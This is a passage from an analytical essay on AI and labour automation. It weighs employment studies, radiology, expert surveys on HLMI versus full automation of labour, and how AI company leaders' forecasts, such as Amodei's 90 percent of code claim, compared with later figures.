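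METR studied Anthropic from outside, but it looked at the speed of progress rather than the share of work Claude leads. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that most of the acceleration probably came from AI's contribution to research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026), so other people can't fully check METR's reasoning.

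If the estimates are roughly right, AI has taken the lead in a substantial part of AI research, a demanding occupation, without learning as people do. This is some evidence against the general-learner position, but AI research is unusually well suited to AI. Its records are mostly code and text, its experiments often give numerical results, and the employer is the company that makes the model.

### What has happened to employment

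The clearest warning sign is among young workers. In *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. Exposure measures how many of an occupation's tasks AI might do or help with. Their 2025 paper, which used records from the payroll company ADP, found little difference by exposure among older workers.

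The 19 percent gap compares employment in the exposed group with employment among its peers, so it isn't the share of these people who lost their jobs. If employment in the exposed group fell from 100 to 91 while employment among its peers grew from 100 to 112, the gap would be about 19 percent. Some of the gap could also come from young people who took other jobs instead, since each of them makes the exposed group smaller and the other group larger. The exposed group is also a small part of the workforce. If people of this age hold 7 percent of all jobs and a quarter of those jobs are in the most exposed occupations, the whole gap amounts to about 0.3 percent of employment.

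This kind of comparison can show that exposed and unexposed occupations have diverged, but not that AI caused it. A 2026 review by Brookings mentions several other differences between the occupations, including how much employers over-hired during the pandemic. It cites Iscenko and Millet, who found that job advertisements in exposed occupations began to fall in 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and think rising interest rates fit the timing better than AI does. It also cites Eckhardt and Goldschlag, who found in a public household survey that unemployment had risen less among workers in exposed occupations. The survey is too small to give precise estimates for narrow age groups, so it doesn't rule out a problem confined to the young.

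The Banque de France (2026), in *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people*, found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount. Stable headcount is weak evidence that AI is having no effect on employment, because hiring would normally fall first. If a firm that replaces a tenth of its staff every year cuts hiring by a fifth, its workforce shrinks by only 2 percent that year, but people looking for their first job notice at once.

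Canadian data give a reason to doubt that AI is the main cause of the fall in hiring of young people. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, and young people's hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). A general slowdown would produce that pattern. AI could still have worsened the decline in exposed jobs, but researchers who looked only at those jobs would have blamed AI for all of it.

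Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard avoided some of these problems by asking people whether they used AI. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), they linked surveys of about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of pay and hours. Workers who used chatbots saved about 3 percent of their time, or roughly an hour a week. Their earnings and recorded hours did not change, and the results ruled out average effects larger than 1 percent. The study is better evidence about people who already had jobs than about people whom employers never hired. Its data also end in 2024, before coding agents worked well.

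Freelance work should react faster than ordinary employment, because a client can stop buying it without dismissing anyone. Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of UCLA followed nearly 50,000 freelancers on Upwork from 2021 to March 2026. Demand fell by about 7 percent in the categories most exposed to AI, according to SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026). Education, work history and client ratings became weaker predictors of who would be hired, while the hourly rate became a stronger one. Clients may care less about hiring an expert once AI can help a cheaper freelancer do acceptable work. If so, experience protects workers less than the general-learner position suggests, at least in jobs too short for workers to learn much about the client.

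Some work is growing. *Work at the Frontier*, a joint study by OpenAI and Upwork, found that freelance projects related to AI had larger budgets and more hours. Both companies benefit from the impression that AI creates work. Growth in these projects also doesn't show that the freelancers who lost other work are getting these projects.

The mix of occupations in the American economy has changed since ChatGPT's release at about the same pace as in the early years of commercial computers and the internet, according to a Brookings review. Fewer than one in five firms used AI when the review appeared. The review also warns against relying on companies' own explanations for job cuts, because a chief executive would rather credit AI than admit to overhiring.

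### Radiology

AI became good at the best-known task in radiology earlier than in most occupations, so there has been more time to see the effects. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that AI would do better within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten.

He was partly right about reading images. In 2017 Pranav Rajpurkar and colleagues at Stanford reported in *CheXNet* that their system detected pneumonia in a set of chest X-rays better than the average of four radiologists. In 2023 Kristina Lång and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Oncology* on a Swedish trial that used AI in actual breast screening of more than 80,000 women. When AI helped to decide which mammograms needed a second reader, radiologists did 44 percent fewer readings and found at least as many cancers.

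But the number of radiologists grew. The Neiman Health Policy Institute counted about 30,700 in the US Medicare programme in 2014 and about 36,000 in 2023. At the Mayo Clinic, the number rose 55 percent between 2016 and 2025, according to Steve Lohr's 2025 *New York Times* article, *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon*. Hinton told Lohr that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

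Deena Mousa, in a 2025 article for *Works in Progress*, cites a study of three hospitals in which radiologists spent only 36 percent of their time reading images. They also talk to patients and other doctors, supervise scans and teach. If AI halved the reading time and changed nothing else, each scan would need 18 percent less of a radiologist's time, and hospitals would need as many radiologists as before once they did 22 percent more scans. If the number of scans grew by 3 percent a year, that would take less than seven years.

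Most of the available systems are also narrow. One might look for a stroke on a brain scan and another for a nodule in a lung, while a radiologist has to notice whatever is there. Hundreds of specialised products together therefore still haven't covered a radiologist's whole job. Law and insurance have slowed adoption too, and American hospitals usually need a doctor to sign the report. The case supports the remaining-work position that a system doing a task well doesn't remove the job. It can't show how many radiologists hospitals would keep if one system could do the whole job, because no such system existed during those years.

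### What the evidence favours, and what would separate the positions

So far, the evidence favours a modest version of the general-learner position over the claim that existing methods could already automate most office work. AI does many self-contained professional tasks well, but it fails at most complete freelance projects, and no large occupation has yet disappeared. However, the failures often come from poor computer use, weak judgement or inaccurate work, which developers might fix without continual learning. Bricken and Douglas also made their claim about existing methods on the condition that companies collect data for every kind of job, so the slow spread of AI through firms that haven't collected such data doesn't refute it.

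The gap between young and experienced workers fits the idea that local knowledge protects people, but it fits several other explanations just as well. Employers often cut hiring before they dismiss anyone, and beginners may do more of the self-contained tasks that AI is good at.

An employer could test on-the-job learning directly by giving an AI agent and a new employee the same job for six months and counting the corrections each needed. The agent could keep notes but not change its weights. If the agent improved as much as the employee, Patel would be wrong that notes can't support a whole job. If it did well on self-contained tasks but still needed the same corrections after six months, his argument would look much stronger.

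The strongest evidence for the specialised-systems position would be a sharp fall in total employment in a large occupation, including among experienced workers, while models still needed separate training for each new task. Insurance claims handling would be a reasonable place to look, because many firms do it in similar ways. For AI to be the likely cause, the fall would have to begin after firms adopted the systems and be larger at firms that used them more.

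Slow adoption is harder to test, because a firm may keep its staff either because it hasn't reorganised or because AI can't do their work. New firms can help distinguish these explanations, since they have no old procedures to replace. If they can match established competitors with a fifth of the staff, the need to reorganise is probably holding the older firms back. If they have to hire nearly as many people, AI probably still lacks something the work requires.

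## What surveys forecast for general AI and for labour

Forecasts can show whether informed people treat general AI and the automation of labour as one event, although neither forecasts nor data on today's jobs can establish what will happen once machines can do everything that people do. Someone who thinks that mass automation needs general AI and follows quickly from it should give nearly the same date for both. Someone who thinks specialised systems are enough could put automation first, while someone who expects people to keep much of their work should put automation much later than general AI, if ever.

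Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, asked AI researchers in 2012 and 2013 about "high-level machine intelligence", which they defined as a machine that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Their survey therefore can't be used to compare forecasts for general AI with forecasts for the automation of most occupations, because respondents gave a single date for both.

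### Two questions about the same machines

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers who have published at leading AI venues, asking about tasks and occupations separately. For the 2023 round it wrote to about 20,000 researchers, and 2,778 took part. According to the project's *FAQ*, the invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so that people with strong views on AI's dangers would be no more likely than others to respond.

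Each respondent saw only some of the questions, chosen at random. Some forecast high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) defines as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Others forecast the full automation of labour (FAOL), the point when machines could be built to carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. For both, respondents were asked to ignore work in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as jury service, and to "Think feasibility, not adoption."

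The table shows the year by which respondents, on average, gave each milestone a 50 percent chance.

| Round | Respondents | HLMI (every task) | FAOL (every occupation) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

A further round in 2024 has superseded these dates. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up the respondents' view of advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". But the gap between the answers to the two questions appeared in all three earlier rounds, and it is very hard to justify.

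An occupation is made up of tasks, or can itself be seen as one long, complicated task. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can therefore do every occupation too. This wouldn't follow if machines could do only 90 percent of tasks, because most occupations might still include some that need a person. Developers might need a few years to combine the abilities into a machine that works as a surgeon or shopkeeper, but they would hardly need the 69 years between the two forecasts, especially with machines that were already better than people at engineering. Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising and say they don't know what accounts for it.

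The two forecasts have not always moved in the same direction. Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) became one year earlier, while the date for full automation of labour (FAOL) became 28 years later. Over the next year, both became earlier, HLMI by 13 years and FAOL by 48.

The 2023 survey's forecast dates were 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL, but articles that quote a date from it usually give only the HLMI one. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, checked twenty articles that cited the survey. Of the seven that gave a date for either milestone, six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both. AI Impacts also led with the HLMI date when it announced its 2022 results, and admitted in *2022 AI expert survey results* that this "biasedly" left out the FAOL answers. A labour ministry would plan very differently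 depending on which date it had heard.

### Testing the explanations

The definition of FAOL includes an instruction to think about feasibility, not adoption. This contradicts the common explanation that FAOL takes longer because employers have to adopt the machines. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives this explanation, describing FAOL as requiring "not just capability but also economic deployment". Some respondents may still have taken "full automation of labor" to mean that machines had actually replaced workers, in which case they answered a different question from the one asked.

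The statistical method doesn't explain the gap either. Grace and colleagues got their dates by fitting a curve to each person's answers and averaging the curves, but the gap also appears in the raw answers that Adamczewski published. Half of the respondents estimated how many years it would take to reach a given probability of each milestone. For a 50 percent chance, their median answer was 20 years for HLMI and 70 years for FAOL. The other half estimated the probability of reaching each milestone within a given number of years. For 20 years, their median answer was 30 percent for HLMI and 2 percent for FAOL.

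But averaging means that a small shift in opinion can move the 2116 date a lot. Adamczewski found that opinion on FAOL was extremely polarised, with one large group almost certain that it would be feasible by 2100 and another almost certain that it wouldn't. Suppose 51 of 100 researchers are sure it will be feasible by 2080 and the other 49 are sure it will take 500 years. The average probability passes 50 percent by 2080. If two of the 51 switch sides, the average doesn't pass 50 percent for five centuries. Real opinion is less extreme, but the same effect may help explain why the FAOL date has varied so much.

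Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so respondents to the FAOL question might have allowed for wars or a ban on AI research. This could explain some of the gap, but it could explain most of it only if respondents thought such disruption very likely. When Adamczewski reproduced the original method, the chance of HLMI reached 50 percent by 2047, but the average chance of FAOL didn't reach 20 percent until 2051. For disruption to explain a drop from 50 percent to 20, respondents would have to see at least a 60 percent chance of one bad enough to stop automation.

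The questions that came before FAOL are a more plausible cause. Respondents first had to forecast when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then had to name an existing occupation they expected to be among the last to become automatable, and say when that would happen. They therefore reached the FAOL question with a very difficult job, and a date for its automation, already in mind. People who answered the HLMI question had not done this and may have thought of more ordinary tasks. AI Impacts could test this explanation by asking some respondents about FAOL without mentioning any occupations first.

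Respondents may also have taken "intelligence" to mean only intellectual work and "labour" to include physical work. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, points out that HLMI covers all tasks, not just intellectual ones, which makes it a very high bar. Someone who overlooked this would have forecast a machine that could write and reason but not fix a boiler, whereas a question about occupations would remind them of plumbers and nurses. If so, some of the gap would be the extra time researchers expect robots to take.

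Researchers may also think a job involves more than its tasks. They might picture a task as something short and self-contained, like the ones in most AI tests, and an occupation as years of dealing with the same colleagues and customers. This would resemble Patel's view that a set of skills isn't enough to do a job. But human workers also learn what a customer wants, so a machine that couldn't learn it would not meet the definition of HLMI. If this explains the gap, many respondents gave a date for something much less capable than HLMI.

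Wording can change forecasts greatly even when the event is the same. Grace and colleagues found that people asked for years put an even chance of HLMI 17 years away, while people asked for probabilities put it 34 years away. Adamczewski therefore treats HLMI and FAOL as two wordings of one question and combines the answers. The combined forecast gives full automation a 20 percent chance of being feasible by 2048, a 50 percent chance by 2073 and an 80 percent chance by 2103. Combining the answers prevents people from choosing whichever date they prefer, but if those asked about HLMI and those asked about FAOL were imagining different machines, the 2073 date combines forecasts of different things.

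The gap mostly shows that researchers answer differently when asked about machines than when asked about jobs, so it isn't good evidence that machines will be able to do every task decades before they can do every job.

### Dates for a narrower kind of AGI

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about a less capable machine. Its definition of AGI excludes physical work and allows the system to fail at a tenth of the tasks in each occupation. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that, before 2100, more than half the panel would agree that AGI existed. Assuming this happens, the median expert gave a 25 percent chance that it happens by 2039, 50 percent by 2050 and 75 percent by 2065. Superforecasters, who have a verified record of unusually accurate forecasts, also gave 80 percent, with a median year of 2047.

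The median year of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century. Combining the two medians gives an overall chance of about 40 percent by 2050, and that chance reaches 50 percent in roughly 2057. These figures are approximate because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people.

The panellists were also forecasting what the panel would agree on, which isn't quite the same as forecasting what machines will do. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes an earlier question on which the average expert estimated that 23 percent of panellists would say AI in 2030 most closely matched a rapid-progress scenario. The institute at first reported this as a 23 percent chance of rapid progress, and corrected it after criticism.

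The panel's AGI should be easier to build than HLMI, yet its median date is three years later than the one AI researchers gave for HLMI in 2023. Different people were answering, and the choice of people matters a lot. In another group, which Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* likens to junior AI professionals worried about the technology's dangers, half expected HLMI by 2030. (That group's median forecasts of AI research benchmarks for 2025 were mostly accurate.)

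### What economists expect if AI becomes very capable

A forecast date for AGI is of little use to a labour ministry without a forecast of what will happen to work afterwards. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) asked academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and the general public about AI's capabilities and its economic effects separately. Respondents gave probabilities for three scenarios of what AI could do by 2030, then forecast the American economy in each.

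The economists' forecasts below are for labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, which was about 62 percent at the time. InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* lists the forecasts by scenario.

| Scenario | Software work AI can do by 2030 | Physical work AI can do by 2030 | Participation in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
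| Slow | Half of freelance jobs that take a person a day | Unload dishwashers in some homes | 59.2% |
| Moderate | Almost all freelance jobs that take a person five days | Do the dishes as fast as people and drive anywhere | 57.0% |
| Rapid | Outperform every freelance software engineer | Help in any home or factory in the world | 55.0% |

AI counts as having an ability only if it can use it as cheaply and reliably as people do today. In the rapid scenario, AI also outperforms all customer service agents, paralegals and clerical workers, does years of research in months or days, and writes books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize. This is AGI by most definitions based on ability, and the scenario covers a lot of physical work too. Karger and colleagues told respondents that the scenarios described only what AI could do, and that regulation, social norms or practical difficulties might delay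 its use. These instructions separated capability from adoption more explicitly than a one-line definition of HLMI or FAOL can.

On average, economists gave a 61 percent chance to moderate or rapid AI progress, but their overall forecasts for the economy stayed close to historical trends. The median respondent in every group expected economic growth of 2.5 percent a year, somewhat above the 2.0 percent that government agencies and private forecasters typically predict for the medium run. Economists explained their caution by citing slow adoption, an ageing population, likely government responses, shortages of infrastructure and the history of earlier technologies.

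In the rapid scenario, economists expected growth of 3.5 percent and labour force participation of 55 percent by 2050, with the richest tenth of households holding 80 percent of all wealth. They attributed about half of the fall in participation, or around 10 million jobs, to AI. Most of the rest would happen anyway as the population ages. Participation was also below 60 percent before women entered the American workforce in large numbers.

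These effects are small for such capable machines. Two decades after AI had overtaken people at most cognitive and physical tasks, the share of adults in the labour force would still be almost nine-tenths of what it is now. Participation is about four percentage points lower in the rapid scenario than in the slow one, where AI is a useful assistant. The median economist evidently doesn't think general AI would be enough for mass automation, at least within twenty years.

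There is a lot of uncertainty around that median. According to InvestmentNews, economists' forecasts for participation in the rapid scenario ran from 45.5 percent at the 10th percentile to 61 percent at the 90th. The change would be barely noticeable at the high end, but at the low end participation would fall by more than a quarter from today's level.

Participation is also an imperfect measure of automation. Unemployed people who are looking for work still count in the labour force, so AI could put millions out of work without lowering participation until they gave up looking. People could also stay in the labour force on much lower pay, as they do in Restrepo's model, or do new jobs after machines took over most of the old ones. A forecast of 55 percent participation is therefore compatible with machines doing most of the work that people do today.

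Some respondents may not have taken the rapid scenario entirely seriously. It is hard to imagine an economy in which robots can work in any factory, and someone who couldn't quite imagine it might have raised an ordinary forecast a little instead. In Korinek and Suh's simulations, growth eventually reaches 18 percent a year once machines can do every task, about five times what economists forecast here. Machines in the rapid scenario still can't do everything, though, and weak links or slow adoption could account for the rest of the difference.

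### Disagreement about pace and about effects

Forecasts of whether AI will transform work may differ because people disagree about how fast AI will improve, or about what capable AI would do to the economy. Karger and colleagues cite Cunningham (2025) for the view that the main source of disagreement is the pace of improvement, but their own data suggest it is the economic effects.

They used a variance decomposition, which divides the spread in people's forecasts into parts with different causes. A person's overall forecast should be roughly an average of their forecasts for the scenarios, weighted by how likely they think each scenario is:

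overall forecast = (chance of slow × forecast if slow) + (chance of moderate × forecast if moderate) + (chance of rapid × forecast if rapid)

Two people's overall forecasts can therefore differ because they give the scenarios different chances or because they expect different outcomes within them. Suppose Ann and Ben both expect participation of 55 percent in the rapid scenario and 59 percent otherwise. Ann gives rapid progress a 20 percent chance and Ben gives it 60 percent. Their overall forecasts are 58.2 and 56.6 percent, so a large disagreement about AI progress separates them by only 1.6 points. Now suppose they both give rapid progress a 40 percent chance and still expect 59 percent without it, but Ann expects participation of 61 percent if it happens and Ben expects 45.5 percent, the two ends of the economists' range. Their overall forecasts are 59.8 and 53.6 percent, more than six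 points apart.

Karger and colleagues found that most of the experts' disagreement about long-run economic outcomes was about the economic effects of a given level of AI, as in the second example. If so, agreeing on when AGI will arrive would leave much of the argument about jobs unresolved. But the result depends on the scenarios, which stop at 2030. Two people who agree about AI in 2030 may expect very different AI by 2045, and that disagreement would look like one about economic effects.

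### AI company employees and economists

In Karger and colleagues' survey, differences between AI company employees and economists were small compared with the disagreements within each group. The median member of both groups expected substantial progress in AI by 2030, a small decline in labour force participation in line with population ageing, and 2.5 percent growth. Working at an AI company evidently doesn't by itself lead people to predict an economic upheaval. In the rapid scenario, however, experts as a whole forecast growth of around 4 percent, compared with 3.5 percent for economists alone, so at least some of the other experts expected larger effects.

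Anthropic's staff look much more unusual when compared with the public. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a study published by Anthropic, reports that over half of the company's staff who responded expect AI to be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by 2030. Only 5 percent of American workers expect the same of their own jobs. Anthropic's staff have watched AI take over much of the company's programming, so they may have good reason to expect further automation, but their experience is a poor guide to nursing or building work.

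Among both Anthropic's staff and other workers, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the relationship was very similar in the two groups. This suggests that Anthropic's staff differ from the public mainly in how capable they expect AI to become, and much less in what they think capable AI would do to jobs. Karger and colleagues found roughly the reverse among experts.

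Both results can be right. Sacher and colleagues compared one company with the general public, and the typical member of each group may link AI's abilities to unemployment in the same way even if individuals within each group disagree sharply about it. Karger and colleagues measured those individual disagreements. They also asked about growth and participation decades ahead, whereas the Anthropic study asked about unemployment.

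### What the forecasts imply about dependence

These forecasts are reasonable evidence that experts don't regard general AI as sufficient for mass automation, but very little evidence on whether it is necessary. Karger and colleagues asked what would happen to work if AI became extremely capable. To find out whether forecasters consider AGI necessary, researchers would have to ask how likely it is that machines will be doing most of today's paid work by 2050 if AGI doesn't exist by then. People who hold the general-learner position should answer close to zero, while those who hold the specialised-systems position could give a substantial probability. The survey of continual-learning researchers included a question closer to this one, but only six people answered.

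HLMI and FAOL are also too demanding as milestones for a ministry that cares about *most* labour. Both require machines to do everything, so a single occupation that machines couldn't do would delay FAOL even if they could do all the others. Someone could forecast FAOL for 2116 and still expect most jobs to be automatable by 2050. Asking researchers when machines will be able to do half of all occupations, and when nine-tenths, would show whether they expect a long wait for most jobs or only for the last few.

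## What AI company leaders predicted and what happened

Company leaders make their predictions in interviews, conference talks and social media posts, and they rarely specify what would count as being right. Survey organisers, by contrast, ask many people the same question and usually give them a definition. Some of the leaders' predictions are about what AI will be able to do, some about the share of work it will do, and some about how many people will lose their jobs. A leader can be right about one of these and wrong about another, because firms may not use an AI that can do a task, and an AI that does most of a task may not replace anybody.

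News reports often change the wording of these predictions, so readers who rely on the coverage often judge claims that nobody made. Fortune (2026) reported Dario Amodei's best-known forecast as saying that AI would write up to 90 percent of code within six to nine months, but he had said 90 percent within three to six. *AI Leaders Move Away From Job Loss Narrative* (Mousicos, 2026) said Amodei thought AI might wipe out all white-collar jobs, but his warning was about half of the entry-level ones. ABC Color's *Claude ya realiza el 26 % del trabajo para crear nuevos modelos* (2026) said Claude does 26 percent of the tasks in developing Anthropic's models by itself, but Anthropic's figure was for work that Claude led while people supervised.

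### What AI would be able to do

In April 2024 Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, guessed that AI would be "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year" (2025). Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, compares this with a post of 31 August 2026 in which Musk said that by the end of 2027 AI would do "anything digital (that doesn't require shaping atoms) at a superhuman level".

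The 2024 prediction was wrong on any ordinary reading. In October 2025, the best AI agent could complete only 2.5 percent of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. AI was already better than nearly everyone at competition mathematics, since a Google system had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad that July, as Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* mentions. Musk could still defend the claim by choosing a narrow meaning of "smarter", because he had named no test. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the industry, offered to bet him a million dollars on each prediction, which would have forced them to agree on a test, but Musk didn't respond either time.

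Musk's 2026 prediction is easier to check, because it will be wrong if people still do some kinds of computer work better than AI in January 2028. Free Press Journal's *AI Will Do Anything Digital At A Superhuman Level By 2027-End* (2026) takes the claim to include research, writing, legal work and design as well as coding. Within a month, Musk went further and predicted that AI would outperform people in all fields by the end of 2027 or 2028, according to *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028* (Mehta, 2026).

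Musk's predicted date for AI to overtake people was about 21 months away in April 2024 and 16 months away in August 2026, so it moved back by 24 months in 29 months. The two claims are not identical, but anyone who relied on Musk would have expected AI to overtake people within two years on both occasions.

Amodei's most ambitious forecast is still unresolved. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025, he said that by 2026 or 2027 there would be AI systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things", as Gizmodo reports. Two months later, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), he said he expected models as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners in many fields within two, three or perhaps four years, which moved his latest date from the end of 2027 to March 2029. These models would be able to do any remote work,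 including tasks that take months. He said he was 70 or 80 percent confident and that people might spend the next ten years laughing at him.

AI doesn't meet either description yet, but it is improving quickly enough that neither can be ruled out. On the Remote Labor Index, the best score rose from 2.5 percent in October 2025 to 15.8 percent about nine months later. If the ratio of successes to failures kept growing at that rate, AI would complete nearly 90 percent of the projects by the end of 2027. Two scores are a very weak basis for a trend, especially as the later agents had a larger budget. The index also leaves out physical work and dealing with clients, which "almost all things" would presumably include.

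In February 2026 Amodei told Patel that the underlying technology had advanced about as he expected, give or take "a year or two". An error that large could double the two-year wait from January 2025 to the end of 2026, though it would be impressive for forecasts made ten years ahead.

In August 2023 he told Patel that within two or three years, an hour's conversation with a model could be much like talking to a generally well-educated person. By August 2026 this was largely true. He had limited the claim to conversation, so it didn't depend on whether the model could do a job.

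Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has given later dates and changed them less. In May 2023 he said that AGI might be a few years away, perhaps within a decade. In March 2025 he said five to ten years, and in January 2026 he gave it about an even chance by the end of the decade. He also sets a high standard for AGI, which he says must have all the cognitive abilities that people have, including the inventiveness to come up with something like general relativity from what Einstein knew. These dates are still ahead, so it is too early to say whether his more cautious predictions are more accurate than anyone else's.

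OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in early 2025 that AGI would "probably get developed" during President Trump's term, which ends in January 2029. By September 2026, OpenAI's president was saying that it had arrived. Whether Altman's prediction proves right may therefore depend more on how AGI is defined than on what the technology can do.

In October 2025 Altman set OpenAI a more specific target, which was to have an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and "a true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* quotes him as preferring to define this goal "rather than satisfy everyone with a definition for AGI". He added that the company might "totally fail".

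On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an AI research intern. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines a research intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. When OpenAI set the goal, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described the intern more loosely, as a system that would significantly accelerate human research, according to The Decoder. He also said it was "not to be confused with a human who researches AI", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*. OpenAI published the more exact definition when it announced success, so it had some freedom to fit the definition to what it had built.

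OpenAI reports that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 working days of agent effort for every day of human labour. Agents had become more successful at tasks of several lengths since January. But over half of their successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention, and people still chose the research priorities. A human intern also needs help several times a day, so this is compatible with having met the goal. METR, which is outside the company, found that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a week, which further supports the view that the goal was met.

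OpenAI therefore seems to have met its target on time, under a fairly generous definition. Unlike most forecasters, it could direct its own staff and computers towards making its prediction come true.

### The 90 percent of code forecast

On 10 March 2025 Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that he thought AI would be writing "90 percent of the code" in "three to six months", which meant between June and September 2025. He said only that we "may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all of the code in twelve months.

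He didn't say whose code he meant. The Information took the prediction to be about all code, and on that reading it was clearly wrong. In January, *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (Nolan, 2026) cited a study in *Science* which found that AI had written about 29 percent of American programmers' new Python functions on the code-sharing site GitHub. Microsoft's chief executive had put the share at his company at about 30 percent in April 2025. Fortune put it at 20 to 40 percent for most other businesses.

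The prediction was more accurate for Anthropic itself, but it was still late. In October 2025 Amodei told Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and several companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether he meant 90 percent of all Anthropic's code, Amodei said this was true "on many teams" but not uniformly.

Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* concluded that AI wasn't writing 90 percent of the code across the company as a whole. Drawing partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees, it estimated that AI wrote about half of the lines that Anthropic merged, meaning accepted into its shared codebase. Only a minority of teams had reached 90 percent. Including throwaway scripts would bring the total closer to 90 percent, but people don't usually count those when they say how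 much code an engineer has written. Redwood thought Anthropic would probably need 9 to 15 months from the original prediction to reach 90 percent.

Both estimates can be checked against several later figures. Nolan obtained one from an Anthropic spokesperson, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives two more. The most recent is in Anthropic's *S-1*, the prospectus it filed in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (Montoro, 2026) examined what the company had disclosed.

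| Date | AI's share of Anthropic's code | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Before February 2025 | Low single digits | Merged code, according to Anthropic |
| October 2025 | About 50 percent | Merged code, as estimated by Redwood Research |
| January 2026 | 70 to 90 percent | The whole company, according to its spokesperson |
| May 2026 | More than 80 percent | Merged code, according to Anthropic |
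| September 2026 | More than 90 percent | Code "contributions", as reported by Montoro |

If these figures measure roughly the same thing, Anthropic probably passed 90 percent between May and September 2026. That was 14 to 18 months after Amodei spoke, or three to four times the middle of his range. Redwood's estimate was closer, though probably also a little early. But Montoro points out that the prospectus doesn't define a contribution, which could be a line, an edit or a whole set of changes.

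Amodei was still much closer to the truth than someone who had dismissed the idea. In early 2025 AI wrote only a few percent of Anthropic's code, and many people would have thought it reasonable to forecast that it would still be writing less than half in late 2026.

The forecast was about writing code, which is only part of a programmer's job. Amodei said in the same answer that a programmer would still have to specify what the program should do, make the overall design decisions and judge whether the design was secure. He expected AI to make programmers more productive as long as such tasks remained for them. In September 2025 he complained that people thought his prediction had failed because Anthropic hadn't fired 90 percent of its engineers. He was right on that point, because he had never predicted that it would.

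AI's effect on productivity is harder to measure than the share of code it writes. Redwood guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive when AI wrote 90 percent of the code, because AI makes it easy to produce code of little value. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent estimated that AI had quadrupled their output. Anthropic thought the true gain was somewhat lower.

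The typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. For the third quarter, the prospectus gives an average of more than 45 times the 2024 level. Part of this jump may come from switching from the typical engineer to an average, which a few people running many agents at once can raise a lot. None of these figures measures how many engineers the company could do without.

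Amodei's next forecast about programming, at Davos in January 2026, was much stronger. He said AI might be six to twelve months from doing most or all of software engineering from start to finish, according to Nolan. This would include the design and specification he had left to people the year before. The twelve months end in January 2027. Anthropic's engineers still direct and review what Claude does, so AI is not yet doing all of the work. Whether it does most of the work depends on how one counts the directing.

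Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, wrote in January 2026 that AI already wrote all of his code. He expected most of the industry to report similar figures "in the coming months", and other computer work to follow. He set no deadline, so a slow spread through the industry wouldn't clearly refute him.

### Other forecasts about the share of work

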